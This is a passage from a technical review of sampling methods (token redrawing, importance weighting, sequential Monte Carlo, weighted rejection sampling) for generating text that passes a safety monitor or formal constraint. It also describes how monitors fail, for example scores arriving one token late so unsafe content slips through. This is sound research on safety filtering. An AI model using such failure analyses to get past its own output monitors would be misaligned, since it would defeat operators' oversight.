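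Training a classifier on finished texts doesn't guarantee consistency, because nothing forces its predictions at neighbouring prefixes to agree. One way to guarantee it is to train a second language model and divide its probability for the prefix by the base model's. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this consistency explains why estimates built from such ratios have seemed to guide generation better than separately trained ones. But sampling with such an estimate is the same as sampling from the second model, so the result is only as close to P* as that model is.

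### Estimates and monitors that react late

In the other example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the estimate lags by one token. The base model writes random bits, and the target multiplies a text's weight by e, about 2.72, for every 1 it contains, so each bit is 1 about 73% of the time under the target. The estimate gives each candidate the correct value of the text before that candidate, so 0 and 1 always score the same. The system therefore writes 1 half the time, as it would with no guidance, even though the estimate is never wrong by more than a factor of two. The KL divergence from the target is 0.12 nats per token, which adds up to 12 nats over 100 tokens.

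The same delay would make the filter ineffective in the address example. With a threshold of 0.5, "Sorry" and "Sure" would both receive the starting value of 0.55, and the filter would accept either. After "Sure", every candidate would score 0.1, fail the threshold, and tie for the highest score, so the fallback would produce the address 90% of the time, as often as the base model does.

Several design choices can cause such a delay. Einbinder and colleagues penalize sudden changes in their classifier's score between neighbouring tokens, which they say improves its calibration. But the true h can change suddenly, as it does at "Sure", and a smoothed score may take several tokens to reflect the change. The averaging in Anthropic's probe also dilutes the effect of the newest token. If an operator used the Qwen monitor's two-token rule for token redrawing, the system would keep the first unsafe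 token and redraw the second. After one token that the monitor classified as safe, the system could write another unsafe one.

These designs make more sense for a system that stops generation than for one that chooses between tokens. In the address example, a score that arrived one token late would still end the answer after "Sure" and before the address. Choosing between tokens requires a score that already reflects the candidate, and a late score can only show that an earlier token was a mistake. Rohatgi and colleagues use late scores to detect such mistakes in a method that sometimes deletes what it has written. They found that trained estimates can reveal a mistake in time. On a bracket-matching task with 17 tokens to write, token-by-token sampling often made its first mistake at the fourth, fifth, sixth or eighth token, and the estimated h then fell quickly, long before the text was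 finished.

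## Importance weights and sequential Monte Carlo

Token redrawing makes some answers too common and others too rare, and the accepted masses show by how much. For any passing answer x, P*(x)/q(x) equals ∏α(x)/G. G is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so a system can write several drafts by redrawing and use the product of the accepted masses along each draft as its relative importance weight.

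### Weighting finished drafts

In the two-letter example, AB has a weight of 1/2 because the monitor rejects half the probability after the A. BA and BB have weights of 1. Redrawing produces AB half the time and BA and BB a quarter of the time each. Multiplying these probabilities by the weights gives 1/4 for each text, and rescaling them to sum to one gives 1/3 each, as in P*.

An operator can estimate an average under P*, such as average answer length, by taking the weighted average over the drafts. The system delivers an answer by resampling, which means picking one draft with probability proportional to its weight. With few drafts this only approximates P*. The table shows how quickly the approximation improves as drafts are added, first for the two-letter example and then for the earlier prompt on which the base model opens with unsafe content 20% of the time and the monitor misses 5%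 of the wordings.

| Drafts | AB delivered | Unsafe answer delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (redrawing) | 50.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 41.7% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 37.3% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 1.4% |
| P* | 33.3% | 1.2% |

Generating four drafts and choosing among them by weight removes most of the unsafe answers that redrawing adds. A draft with an unsafe opening has a weight of 0.05, so it is rarely chosen over a draft with a safe opening.

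But the system chooses among drafts using only their relative weights. If a prompt leads every draft to open with unsafe content, all the weights are equally low and the system still delivers an unsafe answer, as sampling from P* would. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of G, so an operator could detect this problem by having the system refuse whenever the average is very low.

The weights require α at every position. With masking, α requires no extra computation, because the system already sums the probability of the allowed tokens to rescale them. If the monitor is too slow to check the whole vocabulary, the system has to estimate α from a few checks. DISC, a correction for masking by Ye and colleagues, also uses importance sampling, and its bias disappears only in the limit. They list phrases that must comply with safety standards among its uses.

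### Uneven weights on long answers

Small differences in α compound over a long answer. Suppose a text consists of many pairs of letters, each following the two-letter rule. Every pair that opens with A halves the weight, so a draft with 30 such pairs has about a thousandth the weight of one with 20.

The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted drafts a weighted set is worth:

(Σw)² / Σw².

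The effective sample size of M weighted drafts is M if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single draft has all the weight. Ten drafts, one with a weight of 1 and nine with a weight of 0.1 each, have an effective sample size of 3.3.

In the paired text, each pair multiplies the effective sample size of a large set of drafts by 0.9. For a thousand drafts, it falls to about 349 after ten pairs and about five after 50. After 100 pairs the calculated value is below one, which means that a few drafts hold most of the weight and a thousand is far too few. Restarting until a draft passes would take 18 drafts on average for ten pairs and 1.8 million for 50. Weighting is a large improvement, but the number of drafts it needs still grows exponentially with the number of pairs.

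*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) cites a general result that the number of drafts needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the distribution that produces the drafts. In the paired text, KL(P*‖q) is about 0.057 nats per pair, so the divergence grows in proportion to length.

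### Sequential Monte Carlo, step by step

Much of this cost comes from waiting until the end. A draft that has lost nearly all its weight by the halfway point is unlikely to win, but the system still finishes it. Sequential Monte Carlo, or SMC, compares the drafts while it writes them. It starts with M empty drafts, called particles, each with a weight of 1, and repeats three steps until all of them are finished:

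1. Extend each unfinished particle by one token, drawn from those the monitor accepts.
2. Multiply each particle's weight by the accepted mass α at that position.
3. Draw M particles from the current set, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, and give each one the average weight.

The third step tends to copy heavy particles and drop light ones. Suppose four particles in the two-letter example have started with A, A, B and B. At the second position their weights become 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The system then makes an average of 0.67 copies of each A particle and 1.33 of each B particle, so the expected share of AB is one third. In the paired text, resampling after every pair resets the weights to be equal, so they no longer compound over the length of the text.

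This is also why resampling removes drafts in dead ends. After "mortg", α is tiny, so the particle almost certainly disappears at the next resampling. In a true dead end, α eventually falls to zero and the particle is certain to be removed. SMC then replaces the failed draft with a copy of one that is already partly written, whereas restarting would begin again from scratch.

However, resampling can act only after α has fallen. If an unsafe opening triggers its first rejection 50 tokens later, the particles that contain it keep their full weight until then. By that time every particle may share the opening, leaving no alternative to copy.

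Each round of resampling reduces variety, and after enough rounds, all the particles descend from a single early draft. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) accepts less varied samples in exchange for more representative ones. A common compromise is to resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, such as a third of M in Loula and colleagues' system.

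Other methods are meant to restore the variety. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) adds Metropolis–Hastings steps, which propose a change to a particle and accept or reject it by a rule that preserves the target distribution. In *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025), a learned score guides the particles. An overconfident score can eliminate good drafts early, so the method adds a step that keeps the particles diverse.

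### What is exact and what is approximate

The system estimates G by multiplying together the average weight factors from each round of resampling. This estimate, Ĝ, is unbiased for any number of particles, meaning that it equals G on average. Ĝ times the weighted average of any property of the outputs is likewise an unbiased estimate of G times the property's true average under P*.

To deliver an answer, the system chooses a draft in proportion to its normalized weight, which amounts to dividing by Ĝ. Because Ĝ varies from run to run, this division introduces the bias in the first table. For example, when both of two drafts are AB, the system always delivers AB, even though their average weight of 0.5 indicates that AB is overrepresented. Lew and colleagues note that the bias vanishes as the number of particles grows.

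Letting the system refuse removes the bias. If it picks a draft by weight, delivers it with probability Ĝ and otherwise refuses, the factor Ĝ cancels the division by Ĝ in the selection step. Each passing answer x then has probability P(x), and the delivered answers follow P* exactly, even with two particles. But the refusal rate is 1 − G, the same as for a system that stops at the first flag, and the method uses M times as much computation.

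In *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this idea more useful by running SMC again instead of refusing. They also divide Ĝ by a bound on how large the estimate should be, which makes delivery more likely. They prove that if the scores guiding the particles are always within a known factor of the truth, the remaining error falls exponentially with the number of particles. The theorem does not cover scores that are occasionally wrong by more than that factor.

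### SMC steering

Researchers had used SMC for decades in fields such as robot localization before Lew and colleagues adapted it to large language models in 2023 under the name SMC steering. An operator specifies a rule for extending a text and a rule for scoring each extension, and together they define a target distribution.

The target P* can be specified in several ways. In one, the model writes freely, and the score is 1 if the text satisfies the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. In another, a mask blocks forbidden tokens and the score is α. The first discards a particle whenever it violates the constraint, while the second keeps the particle and lowers its weight. Leaving the score at 1 after masking would be a mistake, because that would change the target to the distribution produced by ordinary redrawing. Lew and colleagues describe α as a form of "hindsight", since it penalizes a text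 for having been hard to continue.

Lew and colleagues' implementation changes standard SMC in two ways. It stores the model's internal calculations for every prefix, so the model doesn't have to reprocess a prefix that several particles share. It also extends each particle in several ways instead of making identical copies, then keeps M different results and adjusts their weights so that the estimates remain unbiased. Lew and colleagues say this takes about as much computation as beam search, an older method that keeps the most probable partial texts at each step.

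Beam search looks for the most likely completion, whereas SMC approximates the distribution P*, and the difference becomes clearer with more computation. With many beams and the five-letter rule, beam search completed "The Fed says" with "no". That answer has a log probability of −11.74, or a probability of about eight in a million, but each longer answer is even less likely. With more particles, SMC gets closer to P*, in which short answers have only their proper share of the probability. Lew and colleagues demonstrated this with examples and a small test of combining two prompts, so their paper contains little evidence about accuracy on practical tasks.

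### Adding checks that are too slow for every token

Loula and colleagues supplied that evidence. They separate quick checks, which a program can run on the whole vocabulary, from slow ones, which it can run only on text already written. They use quick checks, such as a grammar, as the mask and slow checks, such as running a piece of code, to adjust the weights. At each step, the system multiplies a particle's weight by α and by the ratio of its new slow-check score to its old one, so the weight becomes zero if the slow check rejects the text.

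The experiments used ten particles on each of four tasks. In the first, the model had to translate a description of a block-stacking goal into a formal planning language, and the slow check simulated a plan to see whether it reached that goal. In the second, the model wrote molecules in a chemical notation, and the check looked for invalid structures. In the third, it wrote Python code for data science, and the check ran the code written so far on a test case to look for errors. In the fourth, it wrote SQL database queries, and the check verified that each column belonged to the table named in the query. The results table shows the share of correct answers, except for molecules, where the score measures similarity to drugs on a scale from 0 to 1.

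| Method | Planning goals | Molecules | Data science | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Grammar mask | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
| Grammar mask with weights | 0.083 | 0.228 | – | 0.597 |
| Full SMC | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

The data science task had no grammar mask because the model, Llama 3 70B, already wrote valid Python. The other tasks used 8-billion-parameter models. On every task except SQL, full SMC let the smaller model outperform a model more than eight times its size.

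In the third row, correcting a mask with importance weights alone gained 3.8 percentage points on SQL, a little on molecules and nothing on planning goals. Loula and colleagues conclude that masking distorts these formal languages less than it distorts ordinary prose. Most of the improvement in the last row came from the slow checks. Resampling during generation helped on every task except SQL. Full SMC, which includes this resampling, used a tenth as many particles to do as well as weighting finished drafts on every task except planning goals.

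To test whether the more accurate methods were also closer to the target distribution, the researchers ran each method 100 times on one representative problem per task and compared KL divergences. Methods with weights were closer to the target than masking with a slow check on all four problems, and resampling brought them closer still on the planning and data science problems. On planning goals, the correlation between a particle's relative weight and its score rose from 0.14 with a weighted mask to 0.79 with full SMC. On SQL, where accuracy improved least, the correlation was about 0.8 for every weighted method.

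This supports the link between closeness and accuracy, but only four problems were tested, and the slow checks make the correlations harder to interpret. A check that simulates the plan or runs the code nearly tests the answer itself, so including it in the weights improves the target distribution as well as the sampling. A heavier particle is then naturally more likely to be correct.

Golowich and colleagues found a case where accuracy and closeness to the target did not rise together. They used SMC on mathematics problems with a learned score that estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer. On most problems in the MATH-500 benchmark, SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-32, which writes 32 independent answers and keeps the one with the highest score. But when they sharpened the score, accuracy often rose while the guided distribution moved further from the target. They suspect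 that a sharper score removes more wrong drafts but also loses some kinds of correct ones. That is useful when any correct answer will do, but the lost answers would be a problem for a filter meant to leave the balance of acceptable answers unchanged.

### Twisted SMC

Weights made from α record only the difficulties a draft has already met. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, add a learned estimate of the difficulties to come. This estimate, called a twist function, is a score v for each prefix, and its ideal value is the pass probability h. The weight of a particle changes at each token by the factor

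[p(token) / r(token)] × v(prefix + token) / v(prefix),

where r is the probability with which the system actually draws the token. At the last token, the monitor's verdict replaces the estimate v.

The estimates cancel from one token to the next, so only the verdict remains in the weight of a finished draft. A bad twist function wastes particles but doesn't change the distribution they approach as their number grows. SMC can therefore correct the small errors that add up in long texts. If a system draws tokens using the earlier estimate that was 10% too high after every A, the formula raises a particle's weight by 5% after each B and lowers it by 4.5% after each A, which offsets the excess of As.

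An operator can draw tokens from the base model and use the twist function only for resampling, or can also use it to choose tokens. In the second case, the best rule for a single step draws tokens in proportion to p × v, as FUDGE does. FUDGE with one draft is therefore twisted SMC with one particle.

Zhao and colleagues train the twist function contrastively, raising the scores of prefixes taken from outputs that meet the target and lowering those of prefixes that the current twist function favours. If outputs that meet the target are too rare to collect by restarting generation, the method finds them with SMC, using the twist function learned so far.

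The paper's main test did the opposite of safety filtering. It sampled from a 33-million-parameter model to find stories that a classifier was more than 99% sure were toxic, which is useful for studying rare failures. Restarting could take hundreds of thousands of drafts to produce one such story, and weighted drafts from the base model generally included none. Resampling with the learned twist function made accurate sampling possible with many particles. Using the twist function to choose tokens cut the number of particles needed by orders of magnitude, and resampling neither helped nor hurt once tokens were chosen this way.

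### Bounding the distance from the target

Zhao and colleagues also found a way to measure how far the delivered drafts are from the target. Because the average of Ĝ is G and the logarithm is concave, the average of log Ĝ is a lower bound on log G. For an upper bound, the operator needs one exact sample from P*, obtained for example by restarting until a draft passes. SMC then runs with that sample as one of its particles, protected from deletion, and the average of log Ĝ in such runs is at least log G. The gap between the two bounds is at least KL(Q‖P*) + KL(P*‖Q), where Q is the distribution of the draft that SMC delivers.

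In the two-letter example with one particle, the lower bound is 0.5 × log(1/2), or −0.347, because half the drafts are AB. The upper bound is (1/3) × log(1/2), or −0.231, because a third of exact samples are AB. The true value is log(3/4), or −0.288. The gap between the bounds, 0.116, equals the sum of the two divergences. With two particles, the gap falls to 0.058 and the sum is 0.030, so the gap is about twice the sum it bounds.

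An operator could use these bounds to audit a filter on any prompt for which restarting eventually produces an output that passes. On the prompts with the lowest pass rates, where redrawing can distort the distribution most, an exact sample may take too much computation, and only the lower bound is available.

A 2024 comparison of several training methods used the bounds. The table gives the KL divergences for toxic stories and one-star product reviews, with a single draft and no resampling. DPG and PPO retrain the language model itself.

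| Method | Toxic stories, KL(Q‖target) | Toxic stories, KL(target‖Q) | Reviews, KL(Q‖target) | Reviews, KL(target‖Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist | 1.11 | 1.07 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 0.77 |
| DPG | 1.09 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 0.87 |

On toxic stories, PPO did best by the first measure but worst of the retrained models by the second. PPO is designed to reduce the first measure, which penalizes a model only lightly for leaving out some kinds of target text. On a third task, filling in 15 missing tokens, DPG had the lowest divergences and FUDGE by far the highest. The models were small even for 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how the methods would rank on a current assistant.

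Later work has looked for twist functions that are simpler and take less computation. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that drawing tokens in proportion to p × v takes two network passes, one for each factor. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) replaces the second pass with a small add-on that takes the base model's last internal state as input. The add-on increased the base model's running time by less than 5%, although these were diffusion models, not ones that write from left to right. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) also allows scores written by hand, such as a bonus for partial sentences that contain words typical of the desired grammatical construction.

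### How many particles are enough

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, relate the number of particles to the consistency of the estimate v. Let ε be the largest relative mismatch between v at a prefix and the average of v after the next step. They prove that in the worst case, any method that samples from the base model and uses v needs time on the order of (1 + ε)^(2T/3), where T is the number of steps. For 1,000 steps, this is about 2 when ε is 0.001, about 760 when ε is 0.01 and about 4 × 10²⁷ when ε is 0.1.

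If ε is of order 1/T, the number of particles SMC needs grows only polynomially with length. The guarantee is still far from practical. Suppose T is 1,000, ε is 0.001, v never changes by more than a factor of two in one step, and the operator wants a total variation of at most 0.1. The formula then gives about 128 million particles. This number is sufficient but not necessary, and most of the experiments described here used a few dozen at most.

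Redrawing treats every accepted prefix as certain to pass, and its mismatch by the same measure is 1/α − 1. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here because it assumes estimates above zero, but the comparison is still informative. Keeping the mismatch near 1/T would mean about one rejection per answer, and at that rate restarting is practical too. On harder prompts, a system would need a good estimate of h for any theoretical guarantee to apply.

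Golowich and colleagues prove a bound that depends on the average error of v instead of the largest one. They also show that even if v equals h everywhere, SMC that extends drafts with the base model needs at least on the order of √T particles, whereas a single draft generated with the exact per-token rule is a perfect sample. This happens because SMC normalizes weights across particles, so random variation in one particle affects the chances of the others. Their remedy accepts or rejects each extension based only on its own score, and it needs only one particle when v is perfect.

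With an imperfect v, no method that chooses its current drafts without looking ahead can work at every length with a fixed number of particles. But the proven minimum number of particles grows extremely slowly with length, and the formula gives fewer than two for a text of a million tokens.

Their experiments fit the theory better than its constants suggest. They asked a small Qwen model for short stories and guided it with scores that contained known errors. Across 50 such scores, sampling error with 32 particles rose as the guided distribution diverged further from the target. Sampling error fell as they increased the number of particles from 2 to 128, and SMC outperformed both best-of-N and weighting finished drafts at every particle count.

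### A ban on toxic words

Most of these tests concern code, mathematics or deliberately toxic text. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2025) uses importance weights to keep a list of slurs, profanities and other offensive words out of a model's text, which is closer to what a safety filter does.

Their method starts from a complete draft, which may contain a banned word. For each position, it calculates how probable every other token would be if the rest of the draft stayed the same. It then treats the positions as independent, so it can condition exactly on the ban, and samples new texts close to the draft. Because this shortcut ignores how the changes affect each other, the method weights each new text by its probability under the language model divided by the probability of producing it this way, then resamples using these weights.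 In the paper's illustration, "He's full of" followed by an obscenity becomes "He's full time employed", whereas a mask could only have changed the last word.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 8B with RealToxicityPrompts, using the same scoring service and measures as the earlier GPT-2 comparison.

| Method | Average worst score, toxic prompts | Led to toxic text, toxic prompts | Led to toxic text, other prompts | Perplexity |
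|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 0.43 | 38.3% | 7.6% | 14.45 |
| Ban by masking | 0.40 | 32.4% | 6.9% | 14.50 |
| Ban by resampling | 0.37 | 28.0% | 6.4% | 14.50 |

Both methods enforce the same list, but on toxic prompts resampling reduced toxicity by almost twice as much as masking, with no difference in perplexity. We would expect this if masking keeps openings that lead toward a slur, while conditioning makes them rarer. This result is the most direct evidence so far that moving closer to P* can make filtered text safer as well as more faithful.

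In this comparison, the weights may not account for all of the improvement, because resampling also revises words after seeing the whole draft. The paper gives the number of continuations per prompt as five in one place and 25 in another, which makes its percentages hard to compare with other studies. And 28% of the toxic prompts still led to toxic text without any banned word, which no sampler can prevent if the monitor is a word list. As described, the method also requires a lot of computation, because it evaluates every one-token change to the draft. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about two million such changes to a 20-token text.

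### Several drafts in a live assistant

SMC with ten particles generates ten times as many tokens as redrawing. The particles can run in parallel and share the calculations for any opening tokens they have in common, so the delay grows by less than the total computation. Slow checks add more delay. In Loula and colleagues' tests, these checks rarely took more than about 30 milliseconds per token. An assistant that writes 50 tokens a second spends 20 milliseconds on each, so an extra 30 milliseconds would slow it to 20 tokens a second unless the check ran in parallel with generation.

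Streaming is a harder problem because any particle may disappear until the last resampling, so the system may have to retract a draft it has shown the user. Committing to the displayed draft regardless of its weight would be equivalent to redrawing. To avoid both, the system would have to wait for the full answer, so 500 tokens generated at 50 tokens a second would appear only after ten seconds.

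A system can partly get around this by displaying the opening that all particles share, since later resampling can't change it. With ten particles of similar weight and resampling at every token, a common ancestor emerges after fewer than 20 rounds on average. But resampling this often discards variety needlessly, and the shared opening can't be undone if it leads to a dead end. Resampling only when the weights become uneven preserves variety for longer, but the system must also wait longer before displaying text.

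On most prompts, running several particles would help very little, because redrawing is already close to P* and restarting takes little compute. Several particles are worth the extra compute when G is low but the passing answers are still mostly good, as with a strict format or a monitor that raises many false alarms. They are not worth it when G is low because the base model nearly always answers the prompt unsafely, since P* itself then has a high share of misses.

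A grammar program can calculate α for the whole vocabulary at once, but a neural safety monitor has to evaluate each candidate token in context. With ten particles, a vocabulary of 100,000 and an answer of 500 tokens, exact weights would require 500 million evaluations.

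## Estimating the weights when only a few tokens can be checked

Computing exact weights with a neural monitor is impractical because each check takes too long. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that safety classifiers with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters took about 29, 50 and 68 milliseconds to classify one input. At 29 milliseconds each, checking 100,000 candidate tokens one after another would take about 48 minutes for every position in the answer.

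Token redrawing checks only the tokens it draws, usually a handful. Lipkin and colleagues point out that sequential Monte Carlo can use independent, unbiased estimates of the accepted mass α instead of its exact value. A draft's weight is then correct on average, and the delivered text still approaches P* as the number of drafts grows.

### What the number of tries reveals

The system draws tokens until the monitor accepts one, which takes 1/α tries on average. One over the observed number of tries is, on average, too high an estimate of α. With an α of 0.5, the estimate is 1 half the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time, 1/3 an eighth of the time and so on, which averages 0.69. The relative error grows as α falls, so the drafts that should get the lowest weights have their weights overestimated by the largest factor. The average estimate is 0.26 when α is 0.1 and 0.047 when α is 0.01.

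Running the loop again fixes this. The system keeps the token from the first loop, then runs L extra loops only to count rejections. If n is the total number of rejections in all L + 1 loops, the estimate is

L/(n + L).

The last draw is always an acceptance because counting stops at an acceptance. Without it, there are n + L draws, of which the monitor accepted L.

With one extra loop, the probability of n rejections in total is (n + 1) × α² × (1 − α)ⁿ, because there are n + 1 ways to divide the rejections between the two loops. Multiplying this by the estimate, 1/(n + 1), and summing over all n gives the estimate's expected value, α²/α = α.

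Lipkin and colleagues prove that no other unbiased estimate based on these counts has a lower variance, and they find that one extra loop works well in practice. But with L extra loops, the method takes (L + 1)/α draws on average, which is 20,000 draws for one extra loop when α is 0.0001.

### Adaptive weighted rejection sampling

Excluding rejected tokens avoids most of these draws but makes the count less informative. In the two-letter example where B follows A with probability 0.0001, a system that excludes A after rejecting it always reaches B by the second draw. Estimating α from the number of tries would then give about 0.5.

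Lipkin and colleagues' method, adaptive weighted rejection sampling, recovers the missing information from the probabilities of the excluded tokens. At each position, the system does the following:

1. Draw tokens from the base model's distribution, excluding each one the monitor rejects, until the monitor accepts one. This token goes into the text.
2. Add up the base model's original probabilities for the tokens rejected so far. Call the sum ψ.
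3. Keep drawing from the tokens not yet rejected, including the accepted one, until the monitor accepts a token again. Discard this token.
4. Return (1 − ψ)/(n + 1) as the estimate of α, where n counts the rejections in both loops.

Suppose there are two tokens, each with probability 0.5, and the monitor rejects one. The true α is 0.5, and there are three possible outcomes.

| First loop | Extra loop | ψ | n | Estimate | Probability |
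|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| good | bad, good | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| bad, good | good | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The average is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5, as it should be. If ψ also included rejections from the extra loop, the middle estimate would fall to 0.25 and the average to 0.4375.

The general proof treats the rejected tokens as part of the sample and computes an importance weight for the whole sequence of draws. Nearly all the terms in this weight cancel. The factor 1 − ψ remains because the system drew the accepted token from a distribution that had already lost a share ψ of its probability. The factor 1/(n + 1) comes from the number of ways to divide the rejections between the loops.

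Unbiased estimates can still be noisy. In the earlier example of text made of two-letter pairs, a thousand drafts had an effective sample size of about 349 after ten pairs with exact weights, but would have one of about 169 with estimated weights. The noise arises only where the monitor might reject a token, because the estimate is exactly 1 wherever the monitor accepts every token.

The estimates can also be very skewed. When B has probability 0.0001, the estimate is nearly always 0.00005, half the true value. The average is right only because about one run in 10,000 gives an estimate of 0.5 or 1.

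### How many checks it takes

A bad token with probability p comes up before the first acceptance with probability π = p/(p + α). Bad tokens therefore add much to the cost only if they are about as likely as all the acceptable tokens together. Lipkin and colleagues show that the expected number of checks, including the extra loop, is

2 + Σ(2π − π²),

where the sum covers all bad tokens. This is 2.75 in the table's example and about 3 when B has a probability of 0.0001, compared with 20,000 without exclusion.

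Exclusion helps much less when the bad probability is spread across many tokens. If α is 0.01 and 1,000 bad tokens share the remaining probability equally, the method needs 174 checks on average, against 200 without exclusion. A safety monitor that rejects a subject rather than particular words might produce this pattern, because many different tokens can continue the same subject.

In Lipkin and colleagues' pattern-matching test, the method typically checked only two or three tokens per position. It needs fewer checks with a better model because better models put more probability on acceptable tokens.

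### Results on five tasks

Lipkin and colleagues compared redrawing with and without weights on five tasks, using 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The models wrote SQL queries, JSON documents that had to fit a given schema, goals in a planning language, molecules in chemical notation, and strings that had to match a complicated pattern. The scores are shares of correct outputs, except for molecules, which are scored on their similarity to drugs. Redrawing without weights used one draft, and the weighted version used sequential Monte Carlo with five.

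| Task | Base model | Redrawing | With weights | Seconds, redrawing | Seconds, with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 0.530 | 0.569 | 0.608 | 1.07 | 5.33 |
| JSON | 0.683 | 0.781 | 0.903 | 3.78 | 10.51 |
| Planning goals | 0.032 | 0.180 | 0.528 | 0.77 | 2.62 |
| Molecules | 0.150 | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.58 | 1.52 |
| Patterns | 0.570 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.13 | 0.36 |

The gains must come from the weights and the resampling based on them, not just from having five drafts instead of one. The score is the expected score of a draft picked at random in proportion to its weight, so five equally weighted drafts would do no better on average than one.

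The gains on JSON and planning goals are well outside the margin of error, but the 95% intervals for SQL overlap. A simpler method, generating ten drafts without any constraint and discarding the invalid ones, did almost as well on SQL in about half the time. It scored 0.600 on SQL, 0.845 on JSON and only 0.205 on planning goals.

Lipkin and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement on molecules and patterns to the checks used there, which allow a prefix only if some valid ending exists. Redrawing then can't reach a dead end, so there is less for the weights to correct. This is probably only part of the reason, because the check in the two-letter example also allows only prefixes with a valid ending, and redrawing still makes AB too common. The pattern task also scored only whether a string matched its pattern, so a better balance among matching strings could not have raised the score.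 Redrawing already produced a match 99.3% of the time.

On the pattern task, redrawing with exclusion was about 50 times faster than full masking. With the weights and four more drafts added, it was still about 19 times faster. Full masking took too long to test on the other tasks.

### Later comparisons

*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) compared the weighted method, using ten drafts, with a new exact method. The new method restarts after a failure but records which openings failed, so it never repeats them. On SQL, masking scored 0.525, the weighted method 0.567, ordinary restarting 0.576 and the new method 0.578. The differences between the last three are within the margin of error, but ordinary restarting needed only 2.06 drafts per query and the new method 1.11, compared with ten for the weighted method.

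In a rough estimate from 100 samples, the weighted drafts' KL divergence from the base model was about twice that of the exact method on SQL and 1.8 times on molecules, so ten drafts removed only part of the distortion. When about half of all drafts pass, as in this test, restarting is simpler and more faithful.

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results from using importance weights to help choose among ten drafts from a 1-billion-parameter model. The baseline chose the draft from which the model could best reconstruct the input. Adding the weights raised the score from 0.430 to 0.442 when classifying scientific abstracts and from 0.488 to 0.511 when extracting names, but lowered it from 0.346 to 0.302 when translating English into written sign-language notation. Both methods kept the top-scoring draft instead of sampling one, so these results measure accuracy,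 not closeness to P*.

### From parsers to safety monitors

All of these tests used formal constraints, but the method treats the constraint as a black box that returns yes or no, so a safety monitor with a threshold can be used instead. The proof for the adaptive version also requires the monitor to return the same result for the same text. If acceptance is partly random, excluding rejected tokens changes the distribution. The simpler estimate, L/(n + L), still works because every draw has the same chance of acceptance.

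Computing time is a bigger obstacle. At three checks per token, ten drafts of 500 tokens need 15,000 checks instead of 500 million. With the 29-millisecond classifier, these would still take about seven minutes if run one after another.

Lipkin and colleagues describe a way to run the checks in parallel. The system gives every token a random waiting time that averages 1 divided by the token's probability, then sorts the tokens from shortest wait to longest. This produces the same random order as drawing without replacement, so the monitor can check many tokens at the front of the list at once. The system then takes the earliest token in the list that the monitor accepts.

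A probe that uses the base model's internal activations removes the need for a separate classifier. According to the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) from Ant Group, such a probe increased the time per generated token by less than 0.5%. But that figure covers only tokens the model outputs. To score a candidate, the probe needs the activations the model computes after processing it, so each rejected candidate requires an extra run of the base model.

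Checking whole sentences reduces the number of checks further. Suppose a 500-token answer has 25 sentences and the monitor rarely rejects one. With one extra loop per sentence, ten drafts need about 500 checks, or 15 seconds at 29 milliseconds each. However, each extra loop writes a whole sentence that the system throws away, which doubles the amount of text generated. Checking single tokens avoids this because the extra draws use probabilities the model has already calculated.

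A system also needs a rule for positions where the monitor rejects nearly everything. Lipkin and colleagues stop the loop once the rejected tokens hold more than a chosen share of the probability, because simply capping the number of draws would bias the estimates. The system then draws one last token, and if the monitor rejects that too, the draft's weight becomes zero. An adjusted formula keeps the weights unbiased in the other cases. For a safety filter, this means dropping a draft if the model keeps proposing unsafe content, and refusing if every draft is dropped.

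### Tests with safety classifiers

Several methods published in 2026 use a safety classifier during generation, but the closest ones leave out the weights. Einbinder and colleagues tested a threshold filter whose formula includes the accepted mass, but they don't estimate that mass, and they generate only one draft, so they have no other drafts to weight it against.

It would be easy to add weights to this filter. If the system drew a fixed number of candidates at each position and scored all of them, the share that reached the threshold would be an unbiased estimate of α. If none reached it, the draft would get a weight of zero. The current system instead writes the best of the rejected candidates.

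Ant Group's researchers simulated a method that removes risky drafts partway through. They started from 16 partial answers that were safe so far but could become unsafe, and generated 24 different 64-token continuations of each. Their probe scored the risk of these 384 branches, and the model then finished each branch eight times. A separate safety model judged about 76% of the finished answers unsafe. Removing the half of the branches with the highest risk scores lowered this to 53%, and removing the highest-scoring 90% lowered it to about 22%. Removing branches at random made almost no difference.

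The probe therefore helps identify which drafts to drop, but dropping a fixed share of them doesn't approximate P*, because it discards some drafts even when all are safe and keeps some even when all are unsafe.

*C-SafeGen* (2026) makes fewer checks by running its safety model on separate claims instead of on every token. It aims to find an output with a low risk score, rather than to preserve the base model's relative probabilities among the outputs that pass.

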